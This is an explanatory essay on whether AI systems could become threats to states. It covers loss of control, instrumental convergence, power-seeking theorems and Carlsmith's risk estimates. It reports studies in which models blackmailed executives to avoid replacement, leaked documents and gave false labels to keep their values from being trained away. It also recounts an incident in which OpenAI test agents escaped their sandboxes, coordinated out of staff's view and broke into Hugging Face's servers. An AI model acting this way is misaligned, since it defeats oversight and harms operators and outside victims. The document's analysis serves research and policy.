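# Whether AI systems could themselves become threats to states and societies

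## What does it mean to say that an AI system is itself the threat?

An AI system is itself the threat when it could harm a state or a society without anyone directing it to. A small body of work considers this possibility, but security planning mostly treats AI as a tool, with a person or an organisation directing its use. Armed forces use it to plan logistics and choose targets, intelligence agencies use it to sift data, and criminals and hostile governments can use it to attack. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk given in Washington, Kelly (2025) separated the question of whether AI could itself be a threat from the questions of how useful it is to an army and whether it makes relations between states more or less stable.

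Suppose a utility has put an AI system in charge of balancing supply and demand on a regional grid, and the grid fails one winter evening.

A power failure may be a case of misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. For example, a hacker might use an AI to find a way into an electric utility's network and then open the circuit breakers.

An AI system may cause harm by accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, burning it out, because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

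An AI system is itself the threat when it causes harm in pursuit of something that no one asked for. Suppose training left a power utility's AI system with a strong tendency to keep its own software running, and the utility plans to replace it that night. The system cuts power to the control room from which the engineers would have switched it off, which also blacks out half the city.

The blackout looks the same for the first few hours whatever caused it, but the right response depends on the cause. After misuse, the authorities look for a culprit, and if the culprit works for a foreign government, they have to decide how to respond to that government. After an accident, engineers repair the fault and test the software. If the AI system is itself pursuing a goal, the repair may not hold, because the system can react to it. Shah and colleagues likewise sort risks by who or what the adversary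 is, because measures against a hostile person do little against a hostile system. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most accidents, and they judge severe harm from accidents much less likely than severe harm from misuse or from a hostile system.

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) had already drawn nearly the same division for the US Senate. Other classifications differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, lists loss of control under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability. This grouping makes sense to an engineer, since in both cases the system fails to do what its makers intended. It is less useful to a defence planner, because it puts a burnt-out line and a system that resists repair under one heading.

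Real events may also fit more than one category. Shah and colleagues mention a system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. A person might also deliberately build and release a self-preserving system, perhaps for ideological reasons, a route that Bengio lists alongside carelessness in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. This begins as misuse, but once the system no longer obeys the person who released it, arresting that person will not end the attack. Shah and colleagues treat "structural" harms as a separate category, in which many people, firms and AI systems interact to cause harm with no single one at fault.

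### Models, agents and control

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as power grid readings into a forecast of demand. Training sets the values of the very large collection of numbers, called model weights, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware, so switching off one computer does not affect a copy elsewhere. Both training and running a model take processing power, known as compute.

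*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes models as the engine of AI systems, which add parts such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents can browse the web, create files and hand work to other agents. An agent that sends commands to electrical substations can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot that advises a grid engineer can do harm only through the engineer. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

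Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan for a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human performance in nearly every field. Much of the writing on AI as a threat concerns one or the other, but the blackout requires only an agent with access to the breakers and a tendency that its makers did not intend.

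How general such an agent would have to be is debatable. Kelly borrows a test from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Under this test, the dangerous systems are those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a program that can only balance a power grid is a tool, however well it does the job. But Kelly adds that large numbers of simple agents might together behave in ways that no single one does, as ants do in a colony. He presents this as something to investigate, with no evidence yet either way.

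Three more terms describe what can go wrong. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or operators intend. It can be as trivial as a dialogue system insulting a user, an example given in Bengio's testimony. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or very costly. A rogue AI acts without or against the direction of everyone entitled to direct it, and nobody can readily stop it. The misaligned grid controller is a defective product if engineers can unplug it within hours, but it is a rogue AI if it has copied its weights to machines in other countries and keeps opening breakers from there.

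Loss of control is the least settled of these terms, even though lawmakers have begun to use it. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets a higher bar by requiring "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, found no common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

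*Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that "loss of control", in its loosest usage, covers both a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources worldwide. A count of loss-of-control incidents therefore means very little until the person counting gives a threshold. Apollo Research offers one way to set it, with three bands: deviation, where the harm stays below national consequence; bounded loss of control, where severe damage is hard but still possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. A defence ministry would have reason to get involved from the middle band upwards.

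Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes a formality. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes this from active loss of control, where a system's behaviour undermines human control. The idea that an AI system is itself a threat mainly concerns the active kind.

### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a list of the problems that AGI would create for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee the next month:

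1. AGI might suddenly give one side a "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike that disables the victim's ability to strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.
3. It might coach nonexperts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
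4. It might show enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage".
5. The race to build it might itself bring on a conflict, even if the racers are wrong about how close they are.

The fourth item on Mitre's list, artificial entities, is the only one in which AGI itself does the harm. In the others, people do the harm, and AGI changes what they can do or what they fear from each other. In Mitre's description, an AGI with advanced programming skills breaks out of the environment that confines it and acts across cyberspace. It may be misaligned, in which case it causes harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, its goal gives it an incentive to resist shutdown.

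Each stage is conditional, and the testimony assigns no probability to any of them. Mitre argues that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound, and that this is reason enough to plan. In an accompanying video, he says the US government should have plans ready for contingencies that include loss of control and China pulling ahead.

### The trouble with intent

Security analysts commonly judge a threat by the adversary's capability, intent and opportunity to do harm. For a foreign sabotage unit that might attack a power grid, malware and trained staff provide the capability, and a foothold in the utility's network provides the opportunity. To judge intent, analysts read the foreign government's doctrine and speeches, intercept its orders if they can, and ask what it would gain from a blackout.

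The concepts of capability and opportunity apply fairly well to AI systems. Evaluators can test what a model can do, although Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Opportunity consists of the agent's tools, permissions, network access and available compute.

The concept of intent is hard to apply to AI systems. It suggests a mind that forms purposes, and whether any AI system has one is disputed. Settling that dispute would not help analysts much, because the usual evidence of intent, such as published doctrine or the plans of a general staff, does not exist for an AI agent. Its tendencies come from a training process that its own developers only partly understand. Many models write working notes before they act, the closest equivalent to an intercepted order, but these notes do not always reflect what produced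 the action.

Asking whether an AI system shows persistent goal-directed behaviour is more workable than asking whether it has intent in the full sense. A system shows such behaviour if it keeps heading for the same result over time, finds another route when something blocks the first, and carries on despite instructions to stop. An analyst who insists on full intent may conclude that a system without a mind cannot be a threat, and treat every incident as an accident. The British mathematician I. J. Good addressed the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) answered that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated", and added that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. A pilot chased by a homing missile has to plan for it to follow his turns, whether or not it wants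 anything.

Suppose the engineers in the grid example close the breakers by hand. If a bad forecast caused the trouble, the agent will probably repeat the error or stop. But suppose it opens a different set of breakers, locks the engineers' accounts, and then feeds the control room false readings, and each step keeps it running a little longer. A planner can now predict its next move better by assuming that it is in effect trying to keep itself running than by assuming a fault. The planner doesn't need a view on whether the agent is conscious to do this.

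One limit of this approach is that an agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out human direction, so investigators have to check for that separately. The missile is goal-directed, yet nobody would call it an independent actor, because a person chose its target. In a note to the same essay, Good adds that people tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. Observers may likewise sometimes attribute goals to an AI system because they do not understand it, and one odd episode is weak evidence of a goal.

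Most writers on AI risk have made some substitution of this sort, whether or not they say so. Bengio's testimony lists four conditions for major harm: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems are misaligned, their raw intellectual power, and the scope of the actions open to them. These match the analyst's three only loosely, but misalignment roughly takes the place of intent. The *International AI Safety Report* considers both whether systems have the capability to undermine human control and whether they would actually use it. Shah and colleagues keep a mental term, writing that a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm, but a footnote defines "knowing" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training.

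### From Wiener to RAND

The idea that machines could themselves be a threat is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the idea to war in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He argued that such machines might act faster than people could understand or interrupt them, so people had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

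His military example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival, without any malfunction or sabotage.

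Good was more optimistic in his 1962 essay. He guessed that machines able to transform science would arrive in 1978, but he wanted only one, under United Nations control, because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict. Good (1966) then described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still better machines. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

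Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan wrote an early essay on AI as a threat for *War Room*, an online publication of the US Army War College. It appears to date from about 2017, since it refers to "former President Obama" and Sullivan was in the college's class of that year. He wanted the threat from AI to become a permanent part of national security and military strategy, with hedges against an uncontrolled, hostile system. He expected ordinary threat assessment to struggle because there was no precedent to learn from and because governments could not fully follow the progress of companies and universities working on AI. He also thought an uncontrolled system could destroy humanity without malice, by competing for resources or protecting itself.

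His evidence was thin, consisting largely of an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, illustrations from films, and the assertion that any sentient system protects itself. His prediction that private firms would lead the development of advanced AI has held up much better.

Bengio's testimony of July 2023 carried more scientific weight because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind current AI. He told senators that loss of control could become possible in as little as a few years, and asked for secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to research countermeasures against rogue AIs. In a later essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, he listed rogue AI as a national security threat separate from adversaries who use AI, and warned that racing to beat those adversaries could make rogue AI more likely.

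Mitre cites Bengio's testimony for his own scenario of a machine that resists shutdown. By October 2025 RAND had turned the idea into an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

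## Why might an AI system act against the people who run it?

An AI system might act against its operators, the argument goes, because developers cannot write a goal into a model directly. Instead, they reward the behaviour they want, and training strengthens whatever produced it, which may differ from what they meant to teach. Whatever goal the system pursues, extra resources will usually help achieve it and a shutdown will usually hinder it. A system that can plan well enough to act on this comes into conflict with the people entitled to limit it or switch it off.

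### What training leaves open

Most current models first learn to predict very large amounts of text, a stage known as pretraining. Developers then train them further, either on examples of good answers or through reinforcement learning, which means letting them attempt tasks and scoring the results. After each round of attempts, a program uses only the scores to adjust the model's weights, making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

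Suppose a utility trains its grid agent in a simulator and deducts a point for every outage that customers report. The agent can score well either by balancing supply and demand or by taking the outage hotline offline. If it happens to disable the hotline during training, its score jumps and training reinforces the behavior. Scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It can happen without any hostility, because what the utility measures differs from what it wants. The utility can fix the scoring once it notices the problem, but a more capable agent may find loopholes that are harder to notice.

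Training can also go wrong when the score measures exactly what the utility wants. Suppose that in every training run the power stayed on and the agent stayed in charge of the grid. An agent that in effect pursues a steady supply would get a perfect score, and so would one that pursues its own continued control. The utility cannot tell from the scores which of the two it has trained, and may find out only when it tries to replace the agent.

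In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith describes machine learning as a search for systems that do well on some measurable standard. In his account, developers run this search without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an unintended goal could be harmful even if it were small or silly. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

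The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. If it is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. The thesis covers only what is possible, not which goals a real training process would produce.

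The second thesis is instrumental convergence: many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's version is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can work on its goal tomorrow.
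- **Goal-content integrity.** If someone changes the agent's final goal, it will stop working towards the present one, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent is after.
- **Resource acquisition.** Energy, materials and computers are useful for almost any project.

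None of this requires a survival instinct. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason. He pointed out that people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to file would interfere with everything else they want. Giving an agent a modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

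He also added qualifications that popular versions of the argument often omit. Acquiring things has drawbacks, and an agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent may also not find expansion worthwhile if it has equally powerful rivals or no easy way to use extra resources. If software can copy itself, preserving its goal may matter more to it than keeping any one copy running. It might therefore let an operator unplug one server but strongly resist being retrained.

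Carlsmith's version is narrower, applying only to systems that plan, that understand how power over people works, and whose misaligned behaviour comes from such planning. He expects those systems, by default, to seek power in ways their designers did not intend, because power is almost by definition useful for achieving objectives. In his example, an AI system running a power grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That is harmful and misaligned, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply that town better, or if it resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

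The people who run an AI system ordinarily correct it by restricting its access, retraining it or shutting it down. Each of these would take away something the system needs for its objective, which puts it in conflict with them. A strategic system might resist openly, like the imagined grid controller that locked its engineers' accounts. Carlsmith adds that it might instead behave well for a long time after deployment, until resistance had a better chance of succeeding.

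Training has already led simple AI systems to gather resources without anyone directly rewarding them for it. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to grab the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. The experiment is weak evidence that AI systems gather resources strategically, since Carlsmith finds it unclear how much planning these agents did.

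### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this argument mathematically. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible, with later rewards usually counting for less.

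Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Only the reward in the final state counts. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutting down is optimal only in the 6 that give the shutdown state the highest reward, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. If the agent could choose among 99 states by staying on, that would be optimal in 99 percent of cases.

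The general proof works similarly. Suppose one action leads to a copy of every option that another action offers, plus some more. Then for every reward function that favours the smaller set of options, swapping rewards between states gives at least one that favours the larger set. So for most reward functions in environments with this structure, optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. In this work, an agent's power in a given state means how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions.

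"Most" here means most possible reward functions, but developers do not pick reward functions at random. A developer who wants the agent in the example to accept shutdown can give the shutdown state the highest reward. The theorem shows that this takes a deliberate choice, which is close to what Omohundro meant by counteracting a drive.

It also concerns optimal policies, and training need not produce one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to trained networks "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". How far they do is an empirical question. A network that received high reward in training may have learned habits that worked well there without learning to aim at reward.

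*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal. It shows that if changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it towards other outcomes, the procedure tends towards the larger set of outcomes under most settings. This covers every procedure that chooses by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. The result also applies to agents that make mistakes, but it still does not give the probability that real training will produce one of those settings.

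Supporters can answer that some training methods provably approach the optimal policy under ideal conditions, so anyone who builds a system that would be dangerous at the optimum should explain why training will stop short of it. That is a reasonable demand, but it is not a forecast that training will produce a dangerous system.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the whole argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows what the overall probability would be if a reader were certain of each premise in turn and kept Carlsmith's figures for the others.

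| By 2070: | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best people at tasks conferring great power, make plans, and understand how power over people works | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
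| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5 percent. A defence ministry has reason to look at the fourth row as well, because damage of more than $1 trillion would be a national emergency whether or not humanity later lost control permanently. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates through that row gives about a 13.5 percent chance of such damage.

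The total is most sensitive to the third and fifth premises, because they start lowest. Raising the third from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total to 10.3 percent, while lowering the fifth from 40 to 10 percent cuts it to 1.3 percent. Someone certain that suitable systems will exist and be worth building would set the first two premises at 100 percent and get a total of 9.9 percent.

Carlsmith put the third premise at only 40 percent because a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. He also thought that successful deception requires a particular pattern of incentives, and that developers would be watching for it. On the fifth premise, he expected smaller failures to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents did. He thought $1 trillion of damage, about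 six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to several premises can produce a rise of that size. For example, changing the six figures to 80, 90, 50, 75, 45 and 95 percent gives 11.5 percent.

Carlsmith discusses three weaknesses of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The result also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any premise will get at most 53 percent from six premises and at most 28 percent from twelve, even if the two lists describe the same events. Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance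 if someone built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives.

He replies to the first two that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things must go wrong together. To check himself, he restated the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. He accepts the third weakness, calls his result a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for it. He also admits that the whole picture is "a very specific way things could go" and that most of the people he discusses it with were already worried, and restating the argument removes neither doubt. The number is best read as a record of which parts of the argument one careful person is unsure about.

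### Is a useful thing worth pursuing?

Several philosophers accept that power is useful but deny that agents will therefore probably seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow writes that becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether an agent will pursue something depends on the resources required, the risks and the alternatives. Gallow therefore rejects the step in Bostrom's definition from "this would be useful to have" to "agents will probably pursue it". He gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or upgrade itself, it would only deliver the milk later.

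Gallow then tests the thesis formally. He represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, draws that function at random, and asks which option a perfectly rational agent would choose. When there are *n* options, he counts a choice as convergent if the agent has a better than 1 in *n* chance of making it, which is a low bar. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources as such. In a particular decision, the bias towards more choices later can also favour survival or power, but it need not.

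One reply is that random desires are a poor model of a trained system. Gallow assumes them for the sake of argument and grants that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. This weakens the case for expecting arbitrary goals, but it doesn't make power-seeking less likely in every system. A robot sent to fetch milk is safe partly because its errand is short, whereas companies want agents for long, demanding jobs in which more compute and uninterrupted operation help.

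In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the convergence claim. A tendency to seek some power in some situations falls well short of a tendency to disempower everyone. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes the strong version, including the informal argument from misalignment and the power-seeking theorems, against which he had already raised five challenges in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

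Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of a state, which may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people. This objection bears mainly on Carlsmith's fifth premise. It is less reassuring to security planners than to philosophers who study extinction, because defence ministries exist to deal with rivals that want limited power.

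Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, agents could show little sign of the problem today and a great deal later.

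Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent would preserve its goals. Gallow's model supports the idea, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep the goals it has. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. These disputes concern ideally rational agents, which trained networks are not, so they have limited bearing on real systems. Gallow calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

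### Laboratory tests of motive

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI agents would harm the firm using them if they had a motive. *Agentic misalignment* covers 16 models from several developers. Each played an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, the model could leak a military contractor's confidential blueprints to a rival.

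The experimenters could include or leave out each of two possible motives. One was the threat of replacement, and the other was a conflict between the company's new direction and a goal they had given the model, usually to serve American interests. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
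| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

When the experimenters removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone and a model leaked documents in only one run, so the motives did cause the behaviour. GPT-4.1 fits the theory of instrumental convergence rather well: it resisted replacement when replacement threatened its assigned goal, and hardly ever otherwise. Claude Opus 4 fits it less well. In the version with only a threat of replacement, the emails said that the new system had exactly the same priorities, so the only apparent stake was which system did the work. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86 percent of runs. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about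 the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

The experimenters also built the scenarios to produce misbehaviour. They blocked honest alternatives, for example by implying that the rest of the board was out of reach, and adjusted the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites these weaknesses and rates the evidence for self-preservation, from this study and one other, as a "consistent weak positive". Neither study tested slow or subtle forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources in advance. Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real deployments at the time.

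A year later the company published an explanation for its own models, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spilled over from training in other skills, or whether safety training had a gap. It concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools. When placed in an agent's role, the model apparently treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories tend to. In a related test, misbehaviour rose significantly when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

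Anthropic's fix is consistent with this explanation. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI only advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test.

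These results are better evidence for the first step of the argument, that training can leave behind behaviour nobody meant to teach, than for instrumental convergence. Better training data can remove a habit picked up from fiction, but behaviour that follows from having a goal would probably return as systems get better at planning. A model can also do well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

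*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other motives in newer models from six developers. In its most tightly controlled experiment, a model acted as a judge in a training pipeline. It read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to distress AI subjects in an experiment or to help run a surveillance system. The judge had to label whether the Claude model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always no. The experimenters varied only what they told the judge about how its label would be used, and called each model 90 times per version.

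Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls when an honest label would help train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7 percent when the wrong label would have that effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4 and 3.3 percent. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the first version of the experiment, from 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6, but the experimenters had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about more than others do. Defining the labels more strictly cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7 percent. Adding an explicit option to decline also reduced wrong labels, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave them in 26.7 percent of calls.

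This is better evidence of a motive than the blackmail study, because the transcript and the correct answer stayed the same while the consequence changed. The behaviour also resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, because the judge was protecting values in future models, which Opus 4.8 sometimes described in its reasoning as later versions of itself. But these were ethical values of a kind that developers try to teach. A system can therefore work against its operators without having an alien goal, if it applies a learned principle more firmly than they want.

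Other scenarios gave mixed results. In one, a model working at a fictional AI company discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim, and managers told the model to drop the matter. The 13 models tested sent confidential information outside the company without permission 9 times in 260 runs. In another scenario, many models interfered with work they objected to. They usually did so openly, though one model more often did so in secret.

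Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and ran each one only 20 times per model, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The models may also have recognised some scenarios as tests. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. More recently, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent.

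## What have AI systems already done that nobody told them to do?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and meant the agents to attack only practice targets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

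Unlike the blackmail scenarios that Anthropic designed to bring out misbehaviour, this break-in was not staged, and it had a real victim. Other developers then checked their own records and found smaller break-ins, including some that had happened earlier.

### From a practice target to a real one

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag, which proves that it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw is of no use to an attacker. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without internet access and meant to keep the agents apart. It also ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

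The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers handling the outage had not understood that the agents were communicating.

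The fullest account of the next six days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one of them was stuck on an impossible task and posted a request for help in the rebuilt service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

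The agents soon organised themselves, dividing up the work, setting up mailboxes, and agreeing on words for telling each other to wait or stop. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. An agent that had inherited the notes of the board's founder sent out hundreds of assignments. But the coordination sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when none replied.

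The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login credentials left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. They found the credentials on 10 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by the afternoon of 11 July. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, and later arrivals brought the total to about 700.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle users' datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other parts of the company's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reports roughly 17,600 actions in total between 9 and 13 July.

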